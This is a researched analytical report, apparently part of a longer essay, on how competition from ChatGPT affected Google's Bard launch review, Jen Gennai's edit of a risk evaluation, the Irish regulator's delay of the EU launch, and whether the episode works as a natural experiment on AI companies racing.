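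Bard did not restore that lead. At the end of March Pichai said it was as if Google had put "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars. But by December 2025 Gemini, Bard's successor, was doing so well that Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). People who wanted Google to hurry can fairly claim some credit for this. However, Google caught up despite a late start and a poor first product, which weakens the case for a 100-day deadline. It might have done just as well if Bard had come out a few months later.

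Timnit Gebru, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, doubted that reviewers had been the obstacle. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she told the Post. She thought Google had held its chatbots back because it had no business reason to risk its reputation until ChatGPT threatened search. Her dispute with Google may have made her less charitable, but her explanation fits the timing well. Google's reviewers had been warning about chatbots for years, and the company changed its policy within days once its executives thought waiting was the greater danger.

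## The risk evaluation of Bard in March 2023

In March 2023, about three months after the code red, two members of Google's Responsible Innovation group recommended that the company not release Bard. Jen Gennai, who ran the group, edited their evaluation, and senior executives then approved the launch. Gennai has acknowledged making changes and says she added risks to the document. She also says it was not the reviewers' place to say whether the launch should go ahead.

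### What employees found when they tested Bard

Google began testing Bard across the company on 14 February, a week after Microsoft unveiled the new Bing. Sundar Pichai asked every employee to spend two to four hours on it that week, according to Business Insider, and testers sent in feedback on the quality, safety and "groundedness" of its answers. *Google Employees Have to Fix Bard’s Bad Responses After ‘Botched’ Rollout* (Breen, 2023) reported that Google also asked staff to rewrite bad answers, following a list of dos and don'ts. About 80,000 employees had tried Bard by launch day, and Google had invited 10,000 "trusted testers", according to a Pichai memo described in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023).

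If each of the 80,000 employees who tested Bard spent only two hours on it, the total would be 160,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work, which is far more than any review team could have done.

One employee testing Bard wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. Another wrote that its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death", according to the Bloomberg investigation in Insurance Journal. Other testers called Bard "a pathological liar" and "cringe-worthy". The diving answers seem more worrying than the landing advice because hardly anyone will use a chatbot to land a plane, but amateur divers do look up how fast they can safely surface, and a wrong answer can leave them disabled.

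Also in February, an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. A former employee later described the answers more mildly as "just dumb". The two employees may still have agreed about how Bard behaved, because the harm a dumb answer can do depends on its subject. It might waste a minute of someone's time if the question is about a film, but could kill them if it is about diving.

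These comments don't show how often Bard failed, because Google had asked people to look for faults and Bloomberg published only a handful of their findings. The 7,000 readers of the February message were about 9 per cent of the employees who eventually tried Bard, and not all of them agreed with it. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

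Being safer than competitors is a lower standard than being safe. Someone who would otherwise have asked Bing might have been better off with Bard, even if Bard was often wrong. But Google could also expect to attract people who had never used a chatbot and would otherwise have used an ordinary search. None of the published accounts mentions a failure rate above which Google would have delayed the launch, so it is hard to know what test findings would have changed the date.

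### The reviewers' recommendation

According to the New York Times article in Communications Today, Gennai's group had documented before it evaluated Bard that chatbots could produce false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and enable mass harassment online.

Two of the group's reviewers submitted their risk evaluation of Bard in March. According to two people familiar with the process, the reviewers thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready despite its safeguards, and they recommended blocking the release. The same people said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled an evaluation stating that Bard could cause harm.

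Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders decided that Google could go ahead with a limited experimental launch, with continued training, stronger guardrails (limits on what the chatbot will do) and disclaimers. On 21 March Google began opening Bard to people in the United States and Britain who had signed up.

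It is unclear whether this group of leaders was the ATRC, which normally had the final say on such products. The Times described the ATRC's members as research and safety executives, but Gennai didn't mention anyone from safety in describing the group.

### Four accounts of the edit

Neither version of the evaluation is public. The available accounts come from people who saw the process and from Gennai and Google, who had reasons to defend it. In its latest statement, in 2025, Google told Wired that no team with a role in approving or blocking a launch had advised against releasing Bard.

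| Account | The reviewers' recommendation | What Gennai changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people familiar with the process, to the Times | They recommended blocking the release | She removed the recommendation and played down the risks | Not stated |
| Gennai, to the Times | Reviewers had no business judging whether to proceed with an experiment | She corrected "inaccurate assumptions" and added risks and harms | Not stated |
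| Gennai, to Bloomberg | Not mentioned | She added risks and passed the analysis upwards | A group of senior leaders |
| Google, to Wired | No team with a role in approving or blocking a launch advised against it | Not mentioned | Not stated |

Most of these statements can be true together. In her reply to the Times, Gennai gave a reason for removing the recommendation and did not deny removing it. She could also have added risks to the list while lowering the ratings of those already on it. If the two reviewers had assumed that Bard would soon reach everyone who used Google, and Gennai changed this to a waiting list in two countries, the ratings would have fallen sharply, since Google's ratings depended partly on how often a harm would occur. She might have seen this as correcting a mistake, while the reviewers saw it as playing down the danger. This is a guess, since she did not say which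 assumptions were wrong.

Google's statement to Wired is also consistent with what the Times's sources said, but only if the Responsible Innovation group had no role in approving or blocking launches. In that case, the statement would be accurate however strongly the group's reviewers had objected.

Google's publications suggest that reviewers normally had at least some authority. Google's 2022 description of the review process listed "non-approval" as a possible result, and Google wrote in its profile of Gennai that her team put the AI Principles into practice "to ensure" that products had fair and ethical outcomes. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes the review of Universal Dubbing, a service that translates a video and alters the speaker's lip movements to match. People could misuse it to make convincing fakes, and the reviewers approved it for research and education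 only, under what Google called "a strict gating process". Reviewers who could set such conditions could presumably also refuse a product.

Gennai told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in because Bard was an experiment, which also implies that they could have done so for an ordinary product. The two reviewers either didn't know about this exception or ignored it. It may well have been new, since Google's leaders had settled on the "experiment" label only in December.

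Senior executives had the final say on anything as large as a chatbot, so the reviewers probably couldn't have stopped Bard by themselves. Their advice was still worth keeping, because people making later decisions would want to know what the reviewers had recommended. Gennai's rule would have taken away the reviewers' right to make a recommendation, as well as any power to enforce one.

None of the four accounts establishes whether the senior leaders had heard that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. If they had, they considered an objection and rejected it, which was within their authority. Otherwise, they approved Bard using a document that no longer contained its main conclusion.

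The Times's sources are probably right that Gennai removed the recommendation, because she responded by explaining why it didn't belong there. Their claim that she played down the risks is less certain. It comes from two unnamed people who may have sympathised with the reviewers, and Gennai contradicted it on the record. Bloomberg's sources lend it some support, but they may have been the same people.

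### How the "experiment" label changed the review

Reviewers usually assess whether a product is safe enough to launch. If the product is called an experiment, executives can treat the launch as a way to find out, since the company can learn how the public will use the chatbot only by releasing it. When a reviewer reports that Bard often gives false answers, executives have already acknowledged this by calling it an experiment, so they can add a disclaimer and go ahead. The reviewer can still list risks and suggest safeguards, but none of those risks counts as a reason to delay the launch.

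The word has nearly the opposite effect in medicine. Because nobody yet knows what a new drug will do, a hospital that wants to try it on patients needs permission from an ethics committee, which can refuse. The researchers also decide in advance how many people will take part, how long the trial will last and which results would end it early.

Bard's launch had some features of a proper trial, as Google admitted users gradually and collected their feedback. But in its launch post Google gave no end date and named no result that would lead it to withdraw the chatbot. Google still called Bard "an early experiment" in the October version of *An overview of Bard* (Manyika and Hsiao, 2023). By December, Bard was available in more than 170 countries and territories, so the word "experiment" no longer implied a small number of users.

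Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates about the risks. This explanation has some merit, since a waiting list exposes fewer people to a bad product and gives engineers time to fix it. But if Google meant the debate over the March evaluation, the dates don't fit well, because the "experiment" label was already three months old by then. The reviewers' objections may still have affected how many people Google let in at first, or the warnings it showed them.

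### The safeguards at release

Bard's most visible safeguard was a pop-up notice that the chatbot was an experiment and would not always get everything right. Google also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation. Unlike Microsoft, it did so from the first day, although the exact limit was unclear to users, according to Engadget's *Google Bard AI hands-on*.

Google also tried to keep users from becoming emotionally attached to Bard, a risk Gennai's group had warned about. It tested for situations in which people might mistake Bard for a human, and limited the chatbot's use of personal pronouns and claims to be human. Microsoft's ethics team had raised the same concern about Bing's chatbot.

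The safeguards against false answers were weaker. Bard often offered several drafts of an answer, and a "Google it" button suggested searches that a user could run to check it. Both depended on the user suspecting a mistake, and several drafts can repeat the same error. Google acknowledged the problem in its launch post, which pointed out that Bard had got a scientific name wrong in a list of house plants. That error was harmless, but the warning about errors and the button would also have been the main protection for someone asking about diving, where a false answer could lead to injury.

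*멈추지 않는 바드의 발전* (Manyika, 2023), the Korean version of Google's overview, says that an internal red team of product experts and social scientists tested Bard for errors, unfairness and possible harm. Google's 2023 update also describes "extensive adversarial testing" before the launch. Neither document gives the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the red team agreed with the two reviewers.

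According to the update, Google developed several new policies while it built and launched Bard, including rules about what the chatbot could and could not generate. The reviewers may therefore have had to judge Bard while colleagues were still writing the standards for it. One passage in the update wrongly places Bard's initial release in May, two months after the actual launch on 21 March, so some of the safeguards it lists may not have been in place at launch.

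### Errors after the release

Pichai told employees in his launch-day memo that "things will go wrong." Within hours, Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher, asked Bard which side it took in the US Justice Department's antitrust lawsuit against Google. Bard said it sided with the government and hoped the court would order Google to break up its monopoly. A Google spokesperson told Prakash that Bard should not endorse a particular view on subjective topics, so the answer broke the company's own rule, though it harmed no one except perhaps Google.

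In the first week, an Associated Press reporter found, as many of the employees had, that Bard answered some questions very well and made mistakes on others. Bard's responses also included a warning that it was not perfect (Liedtke, 2023, *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test*).

Two organisations then tested whether Bard would write misinformation on request. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave it 100 simply worded requests for content about false stories already circulating online. Bard produced misinformation for 76 of them, according to The Star's *Google’s Bard writes convincingly about known conspiracy theories* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that one result was a 13-paragraph essay on a conspiracy theory in the voice of the man who runs a far-right website.

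In *Misinformation on Bard, Google's new AI chat* (2023), the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate tested Bard on 100 false claims, from climate denial to antisemitism, spending up to 15 minutes on each. It counted a failure when Bard wrote false text without a disclaimer, which happened on 78 of the claims. On another 18, Bard wrote the false text but added a correction. Bard failed on all ten climate claims and on five of the ten about vaccines.

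| Test in 2023 | Bard | ChatGPT with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March and April | 76 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, April | 78 of 100 | Not tested |
| NewsGuard, August | 80 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

The tests measured how readily Bard would help someone who wanted to produce propaganda, and the likely victims are the people who later read that propaganda. The figures don't mean that Bard lied to its users three-quarters of the time. The Center found that Bard usually refused or disagreed when researchers asked a simple question about a false claim.

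By this measure, the employees who considered Bard safer than its rivals had a point, but Bard still failed 80 times out of 100 in August. That result reflects worse on the leaders who approved the launch. They had counted on continued training and stronger guardrails to make Bard safer, yet NewsGuard (2023) found no progress after several months. The small rise from 76 to 80 failures does not show that Bard had got worse, because NewsGuard used a different set of false stories in August.

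A case in Australia is better evidence about ordinary use. James Guthrie, an emeritus professor at Macquarie University, used Bard to research a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into the big consulting firms. Bard generated false allegations against the firms, which ended up in a document that Guthrie and three other academics sent to the Senate. Information Age reported that the group "unreservedly apologised". Guthrie was an experienced researcher writing about his own field, and he wasn't trying to elicit false claims. If the disclaimers did not lead him to check Bard's claims, they probably did little for users who knew less about their subject.

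This evidence does not show whether the employees' worst fears were justified, because the published tests did not cover diving or flying, and Google may have fixed Bard's answers on those topics before the launch.

### What became of Gennai's group

After the launch, ethics staff told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. Google had also introduced community guidelines for the mailing lists and internal channels where employees had voiced their doubts. Google said the guidelines were meant to reduce toxicity, but several employees saw them as a way of policing speech. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a researcher who left Google early in 2023 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large models, called what the company was doing "premature deployment". Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led the Ethical AI team, thought that people doing ethical work felt so unsupported that they would "probably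 do less good work because of it".

Google nevertheless carried out more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before, and most concerned generative AI. It wrote in its update for the year that all generative AI projects now go through a review. If product reviews had been mostly voluntary before, as employees told Bloomberg, this closed a gap. Google also wrote that it releases generative AI to the public only after building in the safeguards that reviewers recommend or require. On paper, that makes the reviewers' conditions binding, but Google doesn't say what happens when a reviewer recommends against release.

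Meanwhile, Google was folding these reviews into "Enterprise Risk Management", its company-wide system for handling risk, and some product divisions had developed their own review processes. In January 2024, Wired reported that Gennai had left her post as head of the Responsible Innovation group and that Google had split up the group. Most of its roughly 30 members moved to the trust and safety department, which deals with abuse of Google's services. Google said the change would strengthen their work.

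That is possible. Trust and safety staff already took part in product reviews, and 30 people could hardly have examined every AI feature Google was adding to its products. There is also no evidence that Google broke up the group because of the dispute over Bard, which was ten months old by then. But the group had been the only one at Google whose main job was to check products against the AI Principles, and after the move most of its reviewers worked in a department with many other responsibilities.

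## The delay of Bard in the European Union

Google opened Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023, although two of its own reviewers had reportedly recommended blocking it. Three months later, it postponed the European Union (EU) launch because of questions from the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). The product was the same and Google was just as eager to catch up with OpenAI, but the DPC was outside the company and had legal powers. Bard reached the EU about four weeks late, with clearer privacy notices and more user controls. The DPC examined how Google handled personal data, not whether Bard's answers were false or dangerous.

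### What a data protection impact assessment is

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, governs the "processing" of information about identifiable people, which includes collecting, storing and using it. A chatbot company processes such information when it trains its model on text that mentions people and when it stores what users type, which may include details of their illnesses, debts and family quarrels.

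Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment when its processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it uses new technology. The company must show that the processing is necessary and proportionate and that it has suitable safeguards (Data Protection Commission, 2024). Google might have had to justify letting staff read Bard users' conversations, decide how long to keep them, and make sure users knew about both.

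A company writes its own data protection impact assessment, much as Google ran its own AI Principles reviews, but a regulator can demand to see it. Google's regulator was Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin.

The DPC does not license products. In its report for 2024, quoted by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, it warned that talking to it early did not give a company "carte blanche or advance approval". Google could therefore have launched Bard without waiting for an answer, but at considerable risk. If a required assessment is missing, the DPC can order the company to comply and can restrict or ban the processing in the meantime. Because a chatbot has to process what users type in order to answer them, a ban on processing can amount to a ban on the product.

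The Data Protection Commission (DPC) used such powers in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). It issued an order under Article 35 to Galway County Council and temporarily banned some of the council's surveillance cameras. It also had the operator of two McDonald's restaurants in Limerick switch off the cameras in the toilets until the operator had properly assessed whether they were justified. In May, the month Google gave notice of its plans for Bard, the DPC fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend transfers of personal data to the United States.

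### From the planned launch to the real one

In late May 2023, Google told the DPC that it would release Bard in the EU by mid-June. On 13 June, Politico reported that the launch had been postponed. Graham Doyle, the DPC's deputy commissioner, said Google had planned to launch "this week", but the DPC had not received a detailed briefing, an impact assessment or any supporting documents, according to Silicon Republic. Gizmodo reported that he told TechCrunch the DPC had asked for them urgently and that Bard "will not now launch this week". *Google delays Bard AI tool rollout in EU* (Clark, 2023) reports that Google said it was engaging with regulators.

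The DPC's annual report gives a slightly different account, in which the DPC reviewed documents from Google and found the assessments too limited and the information incomplete, and Google then delayed the launch to act on this feedback. Most likely Google paused first and sent the documents afterwards, and the annual report condensed the events. The DPC has said publicly that it had not seen an assessment, but not that Google had failed to assess Bard before June.

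Google delayed Bard before the DPC had to use its powers. Doyle told The Irish Times (2023) that the DPC had sent Google a detailed set of questions "and Google paused the launch". No published account mentions a formal order.

Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July. The DPC lists four changes Google made before the launch: in-product explanations where users needed them, an updated privacy notice, a more prominent warning, and more educational material about Bard and its technology. Users could also refuse to let Google review their conversations. Fortune (2023), citing Reuters, reported that users could opt out of data collection and noted that OpenAI already offered people in the EU a similar choice.

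Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, said that Google had "proactively engaged" with privacy regulators. This description was generous, since Google's regulator had complained days before the planned launch that it had no documents to read.

The DPC did not finish its work before the launch. Like Google's executives in March, it accepted a launch with some problems still open, on the promise of later improvements. Google agreed to review Bard and report back after three months of operation in the EU, around mid-October, and to revisit its risk assessments. The DPC later recommended further changes to what Google told users and how long it kept their information. Its annual report describes the DPC as still working through Google's "voluminous and evolving documentation".

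Britain's data protection regulator asked for much the same documents, but later, when people in Britain had already been able to use Bard for 12 weeks. On 15 June the ICO (2023) wrote to Google requesting any impact assessments for Bard or for PaLM 2, the language model underneath it. A company that wants a regulator's permission, or at least no objection, before a launch has a strong reason to answer quickly, and less reason once the product is out.

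### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Google had recently seen a European regulator act against ChatGPT, which had launched before Bard. On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and some subscribers' payment information. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. In a press release reproduced by VareseNews (2023), the Garante said that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected and had no legal basis for collecting it. OpenAI had 20 days to respond. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

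OpenAI and the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali met by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante set out nine demands in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and agreed to suspend its order once OpenAI had met the first seven.

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training | 30 April |
| Let people object to its use of data about them obtained from others | 30 April |
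| Let people correct false personal data in ChatGPT's answers, or have the data erased if correction was impossible | 30 April |
| Show users the privacy notice before they registered | 30 April |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April |
| Let users object to training on their data, if it relied on "legitimate interest" | 30 April |
| Ask users in Italy their age and turn away minors | 30 April |
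| Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May |

Under the fifth demand, OpenAI had to rely either on users' consent or on "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data for its own purposes if people's rights don't outweigh those purposes. The third demand came closest to addressing hallucination, though it covered only false statements about people. A chatbot composes each answer afresh, so there may be no stored record of a false statement for an engineer to edit. The Garante allowed for this by accepting erasure where correction was technically impossible.

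ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had added an information page for users and non-users, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had also given all European users a form to keep their chats out of its training data. The order therefore improved the product outside Italy too.

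After the service returned, the Garante concluded that OpenAI had never run the information campaign the regulator had ordered. This was one of its grounds for fining the company €15 million in November 2024. Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome, annulled the fine. The DPC had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, and the judge ruled that the Garante should then have handed the case to the DPC. PPC Land (2026) reported that the court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

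### Two readings of the delay

On the more favourable reading, the law made Google wait. People in the EU could already use ChatGPT in June 2023, so they might get used to a competitor while Bard was unavailable. Google's leaders had gone ahead in March despite employees' reports of dangerous answers, but in June they postponed a launch over missing documents and unanswered questions. Executives could overrule an employee's objection, but they had no control over the DPC's questions or Doyle's statement to the press.

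The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says the Italian order led to changes to ChatGPT within weeks, and argues that companies would not have made such changes voluntarily. The second claim may be too strong, since Google already had a privacy notice for Bard and would probably have improved it eventually. But it is hard to explain the June postponement without the DPC, because Google had already chosen its launch date.

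On a sceptical reading, Google gave up very little. The delay lasted about four weeks, whereas Google had already left the EU out for 12 weeks after the first launch, perhaps partly because of European law. CPO Magazine's *Google Bard Is Greenlit in Europe After Addressing EU Privacy Concerns* noted that Bard was meanwhile available in a number of other countries. The known changes were to notices and settings. Google reported no change to the model itself, and in August, after the EU launch, NewsGuard found no progress against misinformation.

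An impact assessment is also poorly suited to catching some of Bard's worst faults. Dangerous advice about scuba diving, for example, may not involve personal data. The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so it would not have covered Bard's false allegations against consulting firms in Australia, even if Bard had made them in Europe.

The sceptics are mostly right that European users gained little safety from the delay. Because the delay did Google little harm, it is also hard to know what the company would have done if the DPC had asked for six more months, or for changes that required retraining the model.

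Later Irish cases suggest that the DPC can sometimes get companies competing in AI to accept much more than short delays and clearer notices. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train language models on public posts by adults in the EU. It resumed nearly a year later with better notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from using EU users' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. These disputes, like the one over Bard, were still about personal data.

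Such interventions are uncommon. The DPC counted 391 supervisory engagements with multinational technology companies in 2023 and credited its technology supervisors with the postponement or revision of four planned internet platform projects, presumably including Bard. These figures don't give a rate of refusal, because an engagement can concern something much smaller than a product launch, but the DPC clearly did not delay most of what technology companies did.

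The DPC's investigations after a launch have been far slower. In September 2024 it opened an inquiry into whether Google had carried out any required impact assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2. Two years later the inquiry was still open, according to 24 часа's *403 млн. евро глоба за Google*. But the DPC said it was at an advanced stage, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google, amendată cu 403 milioane de euro*.

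A fine may take even longer to have an effect, because a court must confirm it before the company has to pay. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the DPC had collected barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines it had imposed on companies by September 2026. The threat of a missed launch date probably put more pressure on a company as rich as Google than the threat of a fine.

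## How far the episode works as a natural experiment

Bard's delayed European launch allows a fairly clean comparison, because Google offered the same product in places with different regulators. The larger claim, that sudden competition from ChatGPT weakened launch reviews at Google and Microsoft, is harder to test because researchers cannot expose some technology companies to a popular rival and shield the others. Researchers with this problem look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes one condition and lets them study its effect.

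A good natural experiment needs a sudden change from outside, an outcome that can be compared before and after it, and similar cases that the change didn't affect. The unaffected cases matter because companies change for many reasons. Suppose reviewers at two companies each delay 20 per cent of products. A new rival then threatens only the first company, where the figure falls to 5 per cent, while at the second it falls to 15 per cent. The second company's fall suggests that 5 of the first company's 15 percentage points would probably have gone without the rival, so the estimated effect of competition is a 10-point fall. Economists call this method difference in differences. It works only if delays at the two companies would have changed by the same amount without the rival.

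### Was ChatGPT a shock from outside?

For Google, ChatGPT's success was an unexpected outside event. Even OpenAI's staff didn't expect it. Some of them bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2023). It had a million users within five days. Google is therefore very unlikely to have changed its review rules in anticipation of that success.

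Microsoft is a much worse fit for a natural experiment. It had seen GPT-4 months earlier and was already working on its own chatbot, so the technology didn't surprise its executives, though ChatGPT's popularity may have. As an investor in OpenAI, the company also stood to gain from that popularity.

The technology industry was also cutting jobs. It laid off more than 300,000 people between the start of 2022 and March 2023, according to Fortune. If a responsible-AI team lost staff that winter, the cause may have been the launch of ChatGPT, the industry's downturn, or both.

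### The missing measurements

Neither company publishes the most useful figure, the share of products that reviewers blocked or delayed each year. Google's count of its reviews more than doubled in 2023, but a company can carry out more reviews while giving reviewers less power. The fairness threshold has figures for before and after, 99 per cent and 80 or 85 per cent, but the later one was only Jen Gennai's suggestion of what might be enough.

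There is some evidence that work at Google sped up. Victor reported in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers told staff to work at "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could start and end in a day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. Legal reviews differ from reviews for harm, and Google may have gained some of the speed by moving more people onto Bard. Even so, a reviewer who used to have three months to notice a problem in a feature would now have a few days.

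### What the timing supports

The order of events at Google fits very well with ChatGPT having prompted the change of rules. In early November 2022, the company was still ruling out an uncontrolled release. By the end of the year, Kent Walker had told the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) to fast-track AI projects, and Gennai had suggested the lower fairness threshold. Google's layoffs came later, in January, so they don't explain the change.

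At Microsoft, the employees' warnings, the push to adopt OpenAI's models, the larger cut to the Ethics and Society team and probably the test in India all came before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT may still have made Microsoft hurry more in the two months before the Bing launch.

However, this rules out only ChatGPT as the cause of those earlier events. Microsoft's executives had worried about rivals since at least 2019, so competition may well have weakened the company's reviews gradually, but there is no recent period without competition to compare with 2022.

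The idea that racing would weaken safety work also predates the launches, so it deserves more credit than an explanation fitted to the facts afterwards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that a company will invest in responsible development only until the next dollar or hour would bring a better return elsewhere. Speed is worth more in a race, so the company reaches that point sooner. The argument depends on companies being able to trade safety work for speed, which is roughly what Google did when it planned a shorter review.

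The same paper describes a "race to the bottom", in which rivals keep cutting safety work in response to one another until winning is barely worth it. The evidence from 2023 shows only part of this pattern. Google loosened its rules in response to OpenAI, but no published account shows Microsoft or OpenAI weakening their reviews in response to Bard.

### Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI

Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe", and gave the example that it changed the subject when a user mentioned religion. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a tool for summarising scientific research, and withdrew it after three days of criticism.

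A Meta employee told the Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that by January 2023 employees were sharing memos urging the company to approve AI projects faster. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that the company always wanted efficient reviews, "but the priority is to make the right decisions". The memos suggest that ChatGPT produced the same impatience at a third company within two months, but they don't show that Meta's managers gave in to it.

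Microsoft's team cuts also look less unusual when compared with Meta's. In September 2022, as its share price and profits fell, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, Fortune (2022) reported. The team had dozens of members, and Meta expected most of them to stay in other positions. A spokesperson said it was better to have teams for specific issues than one central team, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*. Natasha Crampton gave much the same reason for Microsoft's cuts eight months later. The two companies broke up their central ethics teams within about a month of each other, before ChatGPT was released.

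Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was a special case because it had a chatbot and chose to wait. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that the company trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. By March 2023 the company was deploying Claude, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

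In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a more dramatic account on a podcast. He said the company had feared setting off an arms race and felt free to release Claude once someone else had started one, according to NDTV. He thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting. The two accounts are compatible, since the 2023 document also includes warnings about competitive races, but the later one is more flattering, and by then Amodei ran one of the largest AI companies.

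CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the release of language models as a case study in costly signals, meaning actions that are credible because whoever takes them gives something up. By that standard, Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is better evidence of caution than any statement of principles. But Anthropic could not have known in 2022 how much it would give up by waiting.

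Anthropic's decision helps to separate the effect of competition on launch dates from its effect on reviews. Anthropic wanted to wait, but ChatGPT apparently led it to release its product, which suggests that competition affects when companies launch. There is no evidence that Anthropic also weakened its reviews. A company can launch earlier because its reasons for waiting have gone, without asking its reviewers to accept more risk. Google launched earlier and also asked its reviewers to accept more risk.

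OpenAI cannot serve as a control because it caused the shock, but it had considered the risk that racing would lower safety standards. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites this risk as one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching the model. OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly would reduce this effect.

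ChatGPT affected all of these companies, so there is no control group for a proper difference-in-differences estimate. Google's reviews of products unrelated to chatbots might have made a better comparison, but the company hasn't published the figures needed to make it.

### Four other explanations

Cost-cutting is the simplest alternative explanation. If it explained everything, ethics teams would have shrunk wherever money was short, including at companies with no chatbot to launch, and review standards would have stayed the same. The first prediction is correct. Amazon also cut responsible-AI staff, and Elon Musk disbanded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in November 2022. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* puts the number of ethics staff affected in the dozens, out of tens of thousands of people laid off by the big technology companies.

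Cost-cutting could also explain Microsoft's March layoffs. Fortune (2023) observed that arguably redundant roles are an obvious target when a company is cutting jobs. The seven people affected were about 2 per cent of Microsoft's responsible-AI staff, judging by Crampton's count in May, while the company was cutting roughly 5 per cent of its workforce. The comparison is rough, because her count included part-time roles and perhaps new recruits, but it doesn't suggest that Microsoft singled out its ethicists. Cost-cutting is a much weaker explanation for Google's lower fairness threshold or Walker's instruction to the ATRC, because neither obviously saved money.

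Another possibility is that executives had chosen their strategy before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. In that case the loosening should have begun before the launch and continued without a sharp break, as it did at Microsoft. The main evidence for this at Google is Blake Lemoine's doubtful claim that the company had already planned a full release of LaMDA.

The reviews may also have been weak already, in which case ChatGPT exposed the problem rather than causing it. A good deal of evidence supports this, including reports that Google's product reviews were mostly voluntary. According to Insurance Journal, a former employee who asked to work on fairness in machine learning said that managers had discouraged it as a distraction from "real work", and that this had affected a performance review. According to Communications Today, Google refused in January 2022 to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi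 publish his paper on the risks of large models, and its reviewers asked for substantial changes, though an executive presentation later warned of similar privacy problems.

But weak reviews alone would not have made Google change its rules in December, because Walker would have had no reason to call for a faster process if nothing had stood in the way of a launch. The likeliest explanation is that reviewers' objections had mattered at Google mainly because executives also wanted to wait, and that ChatGPT changed the executives' minds.

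The fourth explanation is that the old caution was excessive and the companies were right to drop it. According to Fox Business, Google's executives had been wary partly because of embarrassments such as the public firing of an engineer who claimed that its AI was sentient. Such embarrassments had little to do with whether a chatbot would hurt anyone. LeCun's complaint about BlenderBot is similar. If this explanation is correct, the evidence should show that the companies dropped steps that protected only their reputations and that users came to little harm.

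Nobody has shown that either launch caused a serious injury, which gives this view some support. But the companies don't seem to have sorted useful precautions from useless ones. Gennai gave the need for speed as her reason for accepting a lower fairness score, and Microsoft launched Bing without fixing the hostility that users in India had already reported. This view also doesn't conflict with the other explanations about the cause, since ChatGPT could have pushed Google into an overdue change.

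### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Interview research can help show how weak the reviews were before ChatGPT. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) draws on interviews with at least 26 people doing responsible-AI work, some with a formal mandate and others informally. Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The interviewers took time to build trust because they expected to hear about problems that people seldom voiced at work.

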